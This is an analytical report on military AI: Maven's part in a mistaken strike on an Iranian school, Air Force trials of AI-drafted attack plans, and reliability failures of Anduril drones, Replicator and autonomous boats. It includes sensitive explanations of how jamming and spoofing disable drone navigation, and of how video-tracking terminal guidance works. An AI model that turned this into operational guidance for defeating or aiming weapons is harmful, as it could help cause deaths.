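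Armed forces have hit the wrong buildings without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, both before Project Maven existed. American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. A deeper check of the satellite images, or an internet search, could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for using software to check targets, but it concerns a system the military could have built, not the one it was using. Albergotti wrote in March, before Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, so the article's conclusion that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong" was premature.

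Separating the software from its data is also difficult because a commander uses the two together. If parts of the target database are decades old, the system normally works with stale records, and a fair test would include them. The 20-person exercises may have used clean, current data, in which case their results would be weak evidence of how the system performs in a war where targets come from MIDB.

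Nobody has published how many other entries were out of date. If the Minab record was a rare exception, the main remedy is to connect the databases. But if a few per cent of the records were equally old, the military may have hit other places by mistake among its 13,000 targets without anyone noticing, since a strike on a warehouse attracts less attention than one on a school.

### Did speed remove the checks?

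CNN's account supports this explanation most strongly, because it describes commanders who were warned about old intelligence and went ahead to save time. Bloomberg's sources add that list work was shortened from hours to minutes and that the civilian-harm review was missing. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had in recent years come to rely on several intelligence sources, advisers on the civilian environment and confirmation of each target before approval. At least one of these safeguards seems to have been missing at Minab, and another seems not to have worked.

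Even if reviewers take as much care as before, a faster campaign produces more errors. If 1% of the records are out of date, a force that strikes 100 targets will hit about one wrong place, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about ten. Reviewers are also likely to take less care with each target unless the staff grows. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts can spend about 14 minutes on each target if they review 1,000 a day, but less than 3 minutes if they review 5,000. Centcom presumably had more people than that, but it has not disclosed how many reviewed targets or how long they spent on each.

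Still, speed cannot be the whole explanation. The false entry remained for years in peacetime, when nobody was in a hurry, and staff reviewed the building several times without correcting it. Another day of preparation would have helped only if somebody had used it to recheck the site. Hegseth also cut the civilian-harm teams, a political decision that using Maven did not require. Current and former members of those teams told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a larger staff would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran, though they thought it could have made a difference.

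CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts also appear to conflict. CNN reported that the platform contained warnings that commanders ignored, while Bloomberg reported that staff expected Maven to raise a warning and it did not. Both could be true if the warnings were in the older database but did not appear on the screen where staff worked with Maven's recommendations, or if they were general notices about old intelligence that did not mention Minab. The difference affects the remedy, because a better alarm would help people who received no warning but would do much less for commanders who had already decided to override one.

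The outdated record is currently the best-supported cause of the error, and haste is a plausible reason nobody caught it. Maven may have contributed to the haste by making a first day of 1,000 strikes practical. The commanders could still have struck fewer targets, or had staff check every site near a town first.

### Replies from Palantir and the commanders

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is probably a fair description of its duties, because the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the target database. The second is harder to accept in full because Bloomberg's sources said Maven had recommended the site, although a recommendation that repeats a false record is not necessarily a software fault. The agency did not directly address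 the database's flaws, and its spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

In a separate dispute, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Those terms would not have prevented the Minab strike, because a person approved it.

Hegseth told 60 Minutes that the strike was under investigation and that "we never target civilians". When The Philadelphia Inquirer's report appeared, Centcom was declining to say whether AI had played a part. Cooper described the general rule in March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Retired Gen. David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab too. His view was not a finding of the inquiry, but Bloomberg's reporting agrees with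 it. Nobody has produced evidence that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

Human approval of a target does not show that the decision was good. An officer who sees an entry marked as a military facility on a list of recommended targets has little reason to reject it. Approval is a real check only if the officer uses time or information that the software didn't have. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a research institute in London, warned that automation bias could turn approval into "a mere formality".

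Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once directed Project Maven, put more of the blame on the command. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. This makes the promise of doing the same work with 1% of the staff more worrying, because some of the 1,980 people the software replaced might have known that a record was wrong.

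### Using AI to verify the intelligence

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, looking for reasons to disqualify it and for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. By November the company was emphasising civilian protection in its marketing (TIME, *Palantir's New Pitch*, 2026). Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they would like targets to be checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, and a person to review anything suspicious. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an AI agent initiative that moves in this direction.

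Such a check could work well even if it made many mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have outdated records, and that the software flags 90% of these, along with 5% of the targets whose records are sound. It would flag about 59 targets, 9 of them correctly. Reviewers would then have 59 files to examine closely instead of 1,000, and could prevent nine of the ten wrong strikes. These rates are invented, because neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the real ones.

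The software would also need evidence independent of the record it is checking. If the target file is wrong, a program that searches only that file will find a consistent but false description, as the reviewers at Minab apparently did. Public maps and business listings would help, although an enemy who knew about the check could register a school at a missile depot. Someone with authority to delay the strike would then have to read the alert, and according to CNN, the warnings about Iran failed at this stage.

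The military has expanded its use of Maven without waiting for the inquiry. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the system become a permanent programme with its own budget line, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for the 2027 fiscal year. In October the Marine Corps made Maven available to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

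## The US Air Force's experiments with AI-written attack plans

The Maven Smart System already lists the aircraft that could strike a target. In 2025 the US Air Force began testing software that drafts fuller attack plans, specifying which weapon to use, on which aircraft and with what support. The tests, held in Las Vegas, were a series of two-week experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The best-known result is that the software wrote plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would have failed. Like the targeting speeds from the Iran war, the 400-fold figure doesn't measure quality. The Air Force has also published some figures on the quality of the plans, and in the most recent ones the software did far better than human staff.

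### How the experiments worked

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in "battle management", the direction of a fight already under way. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes three of these, made in sequence: whether an object should become a target, which available weapon system would best destroy it, and what other actions the attack requires. Each round of DASH in 2025 focused on one of these three decisions.

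The participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft from screens on the ground or in the air. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), by an Air Force public affairs writer, describes the method. The battle managers first worked through a simulated fight with their usual tools, then a similar but not identical one with software that developers had written during the event. In that first round, the average decision took a seventh of the time, the software produced three times as many valid solutions, and its error rate was about the same as the humans'. This is close to an uplift study, which compares people doing a task with and without an AI system. But the unaided run came first, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

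DASH-2 followed in July 2025, with six companies that the Air Force did not name and one team of its own programmers. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), battle managers received on-screen orders to deal with a target during 45-minute simulations. The software returned a ranked list of suitable weapon systems, often with reasons. The options included Army missile-defence batteries and Navy destroyers. Developers often sat beside the battle managers and improved the code as they received feedback.

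Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said a harder order might need weapons on two aircraft, as well as an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Finding these by hand is slow, but the resulting combination is still much less than a complete plan for a raid.

### Where the figure of 400 comes from

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind DASH, told reporters at a conference in September 2025 that human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted these figures into rates of 1.25 plans a second for the software and one every 320 seconds for the staff, a ratio of 400 to 1. The software produced 3.3 times as many plans and finished 120 times faster.

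The Air Force's own figures differ. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines were 16 times faster than humans and produced 30 times as many solutions. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) repeats the thirty-fold figure but gives a time of under ten seconds. If humans took 16 minutes, a sixteen-fold speedup would mean the machines took one minute, so Ohlund may have been averaging over slower tools or using a different human baseline. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could read in that time.

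The press and the Air Force also left different impressions of the plans' quality. Gen. Claude said that they "weren't necessarily completely viable", and Breaking Defense mentioned the faulty plans in its headline without giving the human staff's error rate. About three weeks earlier, Ohlund had said that the software's error rate was similar to the human one. Both statements can be true, because people also write plans that fail. Ohlund added that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid. He estimated that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%, but the company did not run the corrected version.

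### Infrared weapons in cloudy weather

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Gen. Claude's example of an error, a plan that called for an infrared-guided weapon but didn't account for cloudy weather. Such a weapon steers by its target's heat, which thick cloud can hide from the sensor. "Hallucination" is a poor word for this mistake, since the software left out a relevant fact but didn't invent anything.

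The fault in the infrared plan is harder to spot than an obvious error such as sending a submarine to attack an inland airfield, because the plan names a real weapon, an aircraft that can carry it and a target it could destroy. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know how the weapon's sensor works, look up the weather, and think of comparing the two. The reviewer must also consider fuel, jamming and air defences, with no sign of which plan contains a mistake or what kind it is.

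Some reviewers lack the knowledge to check the software's plans. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that DASH-2 had made him think about using satellites and ships, but that he did not have the training to make full use of them. The software is most helpful when it proposes a plan the battle manager would not have thought of, but the battle manager is also least able to check such a plan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who oversees the Air Force's battle-network programmes, has argued for narrow uses, in which people still have a good intuition for what the answer should be.

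In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts DASH, said that some answers were wrong because the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables. Gen. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks. A missing variable is fairly easy to fix once somebody notices it, but it can spoil many plans in the same way, so asking for ten plans instead of one gives less protection than it might seem to.

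### The third round favoured the software

In DASH-3, in September 2025, the best tool clearly beat the people. In the Air Force's results, which Henley gives in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The people typically took around 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90% faster. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations. The DASH-3 results contradict what readers could have concluded from the first press reports, that the software was fast but careless and the staff slow but reliable.

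The speed advantage was much smaller than 400-fold, perhaps because the task was harder. The software had to account for fuel, risk, timing, routes and supporting aircraft. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves about two minutes, but Ohlund also said the tools needed less than one minute, which would make them at least 19 times faster.

The Air Force scored the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Its public accounts omit the scoring rules, the number of plans and whether the scorers knew which plans a machine had written. A scorer who hopes the programme will succeed might unintentionally score a doubtful machine plan too generously. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, then the host squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that DASH was "true experimentation" and not a test, because people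 go into a test expecting to pass. Experimentation is a reasonable way to develop software, but it makes the scores weaker evidence for a buyer.

Replacing the scorers with an automatic measure would not solve this. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) presents a benchmark of 50 artificial planning cases and warns that the benchmark may give high scores to plans that "would not survive expert review".

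The 97% figure also comes from a single tool. Seven teams took part, and the Air Force published neither an average nor the other teams' scores, whereas the human figure seems to describe the participants as a group. The best of seven scores is likely to include some luck. If every tool had a true success rate of 85% and wrote 20 plans, the chance that at least one would score 95% or more would be about 74%. But luck could hardly explain the lead over the humans, because if every tool's true rate were 48%, the chance of such a score would be about 1 in 15,000.

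Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put the participants under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand and worked with unclassified substitutes for their normal data. The 48% therefore comes from people working outside their speciality, and experienced planners would presumably do better on a familiar task. Still, a real war would also bring stress and unfamiliar problems, and the software had received the same briefing.

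The best tool's developers had also helped it by putting all the data into a consistent format, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form the software could use. The comparison of planning times seems to leave out this work, and someone would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the data changed. Much of the simulation also still lacked weather. Staff added its effects by hand, and Henley's examples are closed airfields and delays, not cloud over a target. The 97% may therefore be weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the infrared mistake.

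Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Some participants were keener. In Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* (2026), Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that they "would love to have them tomorrow", though she agreed that the tools were not perfect. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that people still had to finish.

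### How many useful plans remain after checking

If an expert has to check every plan, the expert's time limits how many plans a commander can use. Let w be the minutes needed to write a plan, c the minutes needed to check it, and v the share of plans that work. If the same team writes and checks the plans one after another, then

workable plans per hour = 60 × v / (w + c)

The staff in DASH-2 took 16 minutes to write three plans, so w was about 5.3 minutes per plan. If 48% of their plans work, as in DASH-3, and each takes two minutes to check, they produce 60 × 0.48 / 7.3, or about 3.9, workable plans an hour. This estimate is only an illustration, because it combines figures from two different tasks with an invented checking time. The software in DASH-2 took less than a second per plan, rounded to zero in the table. The last column assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the faulty plans and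 never reject a good one.

| Who writes the plans | Minutes to write | Minutes to check | Share that work | Workable plans per hour | Faulty share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 5.3 | 2 | 48% | 3.9 | 18% |
| Very accurate software | 0 | 2 | 97% | 29 | 0.6% |
| Fairly accurate software | 0 | 2 | 70% | 21 | 8% |
| The same software, with slow checks | 0 | 12 | 70% | 3.5 | 8% |
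| Inaccurate software | 0 | 2 | 20% | 6 | 44% |

If an expert takes two minutes to check each plan, software that is right 70% of the time yields about five times as many workable plans as the staff. The advantage is far below 400-fold because the expert can check only 30 plans an hour. Halving the checking time would double the output, but faster software would not increase it.

The same software does worse than the staff if each of its plans takes more than about 11 minutes to check. Checking could take that long if reviewers have to look up the weather, the sensor and the fuel for every plan, while the staff can explain their own plans quickly. Reviewers who hurry will miss more errors. If they caught fewer than about half of the software's faulty plans but still caught 80% of the staff's, a larger share of the software's approved plans than of the staff's would be faulty.

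Even software that is wrong four times out of five produces 6 workable plans to the staff's 3.9. But 44% of the plans that pass review would be faulty. That might be acceptable if a failed plan only wasted fuel, but not if it killed an aircrew.

A commander doesn't need 300 plans for one target. The tools in DASH-2 ranked their solutions, so a battle manager could check the first two or three and ignore the rest. The tools' usefulness then depends on how often the highest-ranked plans work, but the Air Force's percentages do not separate these from the others.

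The best evidence on whole teams comes from a larger experiment in May 2026, which linked tools for all three kinds of decision. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes an estimate by Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager. He said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time. This is close to the five-fold gain in the example, partly by coincidence, and is what one would expect if people now limit the speed of the work. But it is one officer's estimate, made after the team had practiced for a week.

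In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the May data was still being analyzed, though early trends showed much faster decisions. The Air Force held another DASH round in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that it freed up operators' attention but doesn't give the share of plans that were workable for either the software or the people. The comparison of 97% with 48% still comes from the September 2025 round.

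## Anduril's drones and the Replicator programme

The Air Force called its planning tools experiments and said none was ready for operational use, but Anduril Industries, an American maker of drones and military software, has described its Altius drone as battle-ready. The Altius is a winged aircraft that can carry a camera or a warhead. In March 2025 Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets" in Ukraine. That November, Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported crashes, stalled boats and dissatisfied users. Some of these failures involved software that was supposed to act on its own, and others had ordinary causes, such as a faulty rotor.

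### Combat claims and the view from Ukraine

Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025, Britain announced a £30 million contract for more. Anduril says it has shipped hundreds of systems to Ukraine and that they have "proven effective against a large number of high-value enemy assets". Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing secrecy laws, but Britain's defence ministry said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with its Altius drones.

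The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after they had crashed and missed their targets.

Luckey's claim and the SBU's experience can both be accurate. Suppose that 100 drones attack, 90 fail, and each of the other ten destroys a radar worth $20 million. The drones have destroyed $200 million of equipment with a 90% failure rate. A commander might accept that exchange if the drones were cheap, but would need to know to send ten for each radar. The commander couldn't work that out from the value of the destroyed targets without also knowing the number of attempts.

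### What failed in the tests

In November 2025 a military plane released an Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could take flight and conduct surveillance. The drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test shortly afterwards. Reuters found both crashes in an Air Force test summary but reported no cause for either. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million.

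The clearest software failure happened in May 2025, when the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's software for commanding groups of machines. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idled boats at over a dozen. The idled boats were a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m.

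Stopping can be sensible when a boat cannot interpret a command, because it might hit someone if it carries on, but a stopped boat is an easy target in battle. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril had misguided the military, and that unless the software was corrected and checked there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

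In January 2025 a Ghost X, Anduril's small reconnaissance helicopter, spun out of control and crash-landed near soldiers during a US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the fault. That August, one of Anduril's Anvil interceptors, which ram other drones, crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

Luckey dismissed the fire as covering 0.0002% of the test site, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025). If that percentage and the fire's reported size are both right, the site covers 11 million acres, more than Switzerland, so Luckey was presumably counting all the land under the test range's airspace. Almost any fire would look small by that measure. Luckey also said that Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base, has more than 200 fires a year with mature weapons. That is a better comparison, though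 it would help to know how many weapons the base fires.

### Software, hardware and unknown causes

Much of the coverage treated all these events as failures of AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that uses software to label news stories. Its labels in *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* describe the crashes as malfunctions of AI systems, without specifying whether software or a physical part failed. They also class the same Reuters story as a potential hazard on one website and an actual incident on another. The OECD warns that the monitor's information does not represent its official views.

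The reported causes are more varied:

| Event | Reported cause | Did autonomy fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone boats idle, May 2025 | Software fault | Yes |
| Ghost X crashes, January 2025 | Rotor | Apparently not |
| Fury jet's engine damaged, August 2025 | Mechanical problem | No |
| Ghosts go astray in Ukraine, from 2022 | Jamming and terrain | Partly |
| Anvil crashes and starts a fire, August 2025 | Unclear | Unknown |
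| Two Altius drones crash, November 2025 | None published | Unknown |

The Fury is a jet-powered drone that Anduril is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Daily Wire's *Crashed Drones From Defense Startup Highlight American Ingenuity, Not Failure*, which defends the company, mentions that a nail damaged the drone's engine. In a more recent hardware failure, a solid rocket motor exploded at Anduril's test site in Mississippi in July 2026. The company called it routine, but Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*, reports that insiders described a slipping schedule.

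A drone buyer should care whether a rotor or a program failed because the remedies differ. A mechanic can replace a rotor and inspect the others. A fault in shared control software can stop a dozen boats at once, so buying more boats protects less against it than against independent engine failures.

### How jamming defeats a drone

Failures caused by jamming are hard to classify as hardware or software problems. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war, and four people told Reuters that the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One of Reuters' sources said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could disrupt flight plans.

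A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The satellites are about 20,000 km away, so their signals are extremely faint when they arrive. A jammer drowns them out by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, the strength of a received signal is roughly proportional to

P / d²

where P is the transmitter's effective power and d is its distance. If the satellite's signal is as strong as that of a 500-watt source radiating in all directions, a 10-watt jammer 10 km from the drone will be about 80,000 times stronger. Receivers can tolerate a lot of noise because they know what pattern to look for, but an ordinary receiver would probably lose its position. A jammer can also imitate the satellites and make the drone calculate a false position, a trick known as spoofing.

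A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the errors build up quickly. If a sensor's acceleration reading is off by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, the estimated position will be wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. A drone following a preset route will then turn at the wrong place or hit a hill its planners meant it to avoid.

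A drone that a pilot steers by video is also vulnerable to jamming, because it needs one radio signal to carry the pilot's commands and another to send back the picture. As it approaches a defended target, it moves away from its pilot and towards the enemy's jammers. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 km away and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km away, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone. A drone that descends behind hills or buildings also loses its direct line to the pilot just before it strikes.

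Software can reduce both problems. A drone can compare the ground below with stored maps to find its position, or keep following a target with its camera after losing the pilot's signal. If a drone advertised as autonomous fails when jammed, the failure therefore shows a limit of its autonomy as well as its radio link.

### Anduril's reply

Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, told Reuters that the incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. She called test failures a "natural – and intentional – part" of how the company improves its systems. She said that everyone in Ukraine had trouble with jamming from the start of the war, and that an updated version of the Ghost, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and showed that the company had learned its lessons.

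The company also published a long post on its website, which Chomsky quotes at length in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. "We do fail … a lot", Anduril wrote. It said more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites, and compared any single setback with the explosion of a SpaceX Starship on launch. It accused reporters of cherry-picking facts, repeating errors and possibly relying on the same sources. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established defence contractors were trying to "knock us down a peg" and would "fight dirty", as they had against SpaceX.

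Anduril responded to several of the specific reports. It said it had corrected the boats' software fault before testing resumed, and that soldiers later flew the Ghost X successfully in the German exercise. In an Altius trial, a software fault had made the launch tube recoil dangerously, but engineers fixed it and the drone flew two days later. Anduril also acknowledged in the post that the Altius and Ghost struggled early in the war in Ukraine, when jamming cut many drones' hit rates to only 10–15%. It said it had redesigned the Ghost using Ukrainian feedback, and that the Ghost X later met new standards both in Ukraine and in US government jamming tests.

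This is a good defence of the Fury, whose engine was damaged two months before its flight tests began, but a weaker one of the Altius, which Anduril had been supplying to Ukraine since 2023. The company says the Altius can launch from the air, but the first drone at Eglin failed to do so. Chomsky quotes no explanation for either crash.

Anduril's method of failing early also doesn't address the sailors' complaint that the company had misguided them, because a company can run risky tests and still tell everyone involved what might go wrong. The Air Force wrote the summary that recorded the crashes, though Anduril's rivals may well have encouraged the bad press.

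### Flight hours without a success rate

Prior told Reuters that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not give the results. Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed.

The hours show that the Altius is more than a prototype that works once for a camera. They do not show how often it works, because successful flights supply most of the hours. If n drones take off, a share f crash at once, and the rest fly for h hours each, then

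total hours = n × (1 − f) × h

A total of 2,000 flight hours barely reflects early crashes, the failures a buyer most wants to know about, because a drone that crashes after a minute adds almost nothing to it. If a full flight lasts four hours, the total could come from 500 launches with no crashes, 1,000 launches with half the drones crashing soon after takeoff, or 5,000 launches with 90% crashing that early.

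A success rate would let the buyer estimate how many drones a mission needs. If 294 of 300 launches had succeeded, about two in every 100 further launches would probably fail under similar conditions. Anduril would still have to define success, since a drone can take off safely and then miss its target. It would also have to report separate rates for air and ground launches, and for flights with and without jamming.

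The two crashes are just as uninformative without the total number of launches. If they were the only failures in 300 launches, the true failure rate would probably be below about 2%. If they were the only two launches from the air, then every air launch failed, but a method that works 78% of the time would still fail in both of two launches about 1 time in 20.

Anduril published somewhat more about the Ghost X, saying that 13 Army units had flown it for more than 1,200 hours in a year. It said one brigade of the 10th Mountain Division flew nearly 400 missions in just over 200 hours and "performed 300 percent more effectively" against its opponents than units without the drone. Anduril's statement does not define effectiveness, and the units may have differed in other ways. The division's spokesperson told Reuters that the Ghost X performed strongly in cold, in heat and at altitude, but needed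 better power management in extreme cold.

### The missile test of July 2026

The Fury, which the Air Force calls the YFQ-44A, has since done well. It began flight tests in October 2025, and in July 2026 it became the first American drone of its type to fire an air-to-air missile. According to Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, Lattice received data on a target's position, an operator told the aircraft to attack, and it fired "as instructed".

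The target existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson told Air Force Times that the missile was inert, which normally means it has no explosive warhead. The test therefore showed that the drone could carry a missile, receive an order from beyond the line of sight and release the missile safely, but it could not show whether the missile would have hit an aircraft that was turning, jamming or releasing decoys. Earlier, in December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma drone had fired at a physical target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 drone had successfully engaged one.

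The announcement could also mislead readers about who decides to shoot. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, a general says such drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". According to the same release, the drones will not employ weapons autonomously, because a human operator always decides whether to fire. The statements are consistent if the software carries out the steps after the operator gives the order.

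The Air Force had awarded production contracts for the YFQ-44A and its rival, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the month before, when neither had fired a missile. Stassis (2026) reported in December, in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, that the YFQ-42A had now fired one too, also at a digital target. The YFQ-44A has flown alongside F-35 fighters, but Newdick (2026) wrote in September, in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of teamwork with crewed aircraft.

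### Replicator's thousands

Anduril also supplied Replicator, the Pentagon's attempt to buy autonomous systems quickly and in bulk. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the programme in August 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) gives the programme's aim as fielding thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025, to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The systems were to be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them.

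Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the Pentagon delivered hundreds of drones through Replicator. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). DefenseScoop describes the original goal as "multiple thousands". If that means at least 2,000, and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, Replicator met less than half of its goal.

T.S. Allen, who had directed the programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, nevertheless called it "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Officials told MeriTalk that thousands more drones were on contract. The contracts are a real achievement, since two years is a short time for the Pentagon. But the Pentagon had promised to field the drones, and units can't train with drones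 that haven't been built yet.

Some of the delay had little to do with AI. In October 2023 the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's purchasing system could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, found that some systems were unreliable, or too expensive or too slow to manufacture in quantity, and that some were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon chose them.

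The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones in an attack, although it had hired seven companies to work on autonomy and control. Asia Times, also drawing on the Journal, lists rudder failures on boats, software that misidentified objects, and vulnerable communications in the Switchblade 600. The Switchblade, made by AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles while its operator looks for a target and then dives into it. The Pentagon chose it for Replicator along with Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost X, but has not said how many of each it delivered.

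Replicator's supporters now judge it by a different standard. They told The Washington Times that it had changed how the Pentagon buys technology. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an insiders' history by Hicks and a former speechwriter, argues that Replicator "was never just about buying drones" and that its core survives under new leaders and labels. The Pentagon has moved it to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of US Special Operations Command. Replicator may well have had these wider benefits, but it did not deliver the number of drones Hicks promised by the date she set.

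Even delivering thousands of drones would not have shown that they worked. The Congressional Research Service asks whether they can fly far enough for a war in the Pacific and cope with the weather there. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation of such questions in July 2024, and it was still under way in January 2026.

### Drone boats off California

The Navy's tests of boats from other manufacturers also went badly. In July 2025, one boat stalled during a test off California meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, who described videos of the collision for Reuters, identified the manufacturers as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies.

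A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain was thrown into the water, rescued, and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separately supplied autonomy software. Each program might have passed its own test and still failed when engineers connected the two.

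The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product's safety and capability. In April, the Navy office responsible for drone boats had called a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats "a major step forward". The demonstration may have been genuine, but it did not predict how the boats would behave a few months later.

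Ukraine's success with drone boats is weak evidence that the American designs will work. Ukrainian boats have neutralised much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but people mostly steer them by remote control, and they cost about $250,000 each. The United States wants boats that travel in swarms without human command and cost up to a few million dollars each.

### AI guidance on Ukrainian drones

The best evidence that AI improves drones comes from a narrower task. Steckler cites a rise from 10–20% to around 70–80% in the share of drones reaching their targets. The lower range is close to the 10–15% hit rates Anduril gives for many drones early in the war.

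In one common arrangement, the pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target on the video screen. Software on the drone finds the same object in each frame, measures how far it has moved from the centre of the picture, and steers the drone to centre it again. The drone no longer needs the pilot's signal for the last part of the flight, where jamming is usually strongest.

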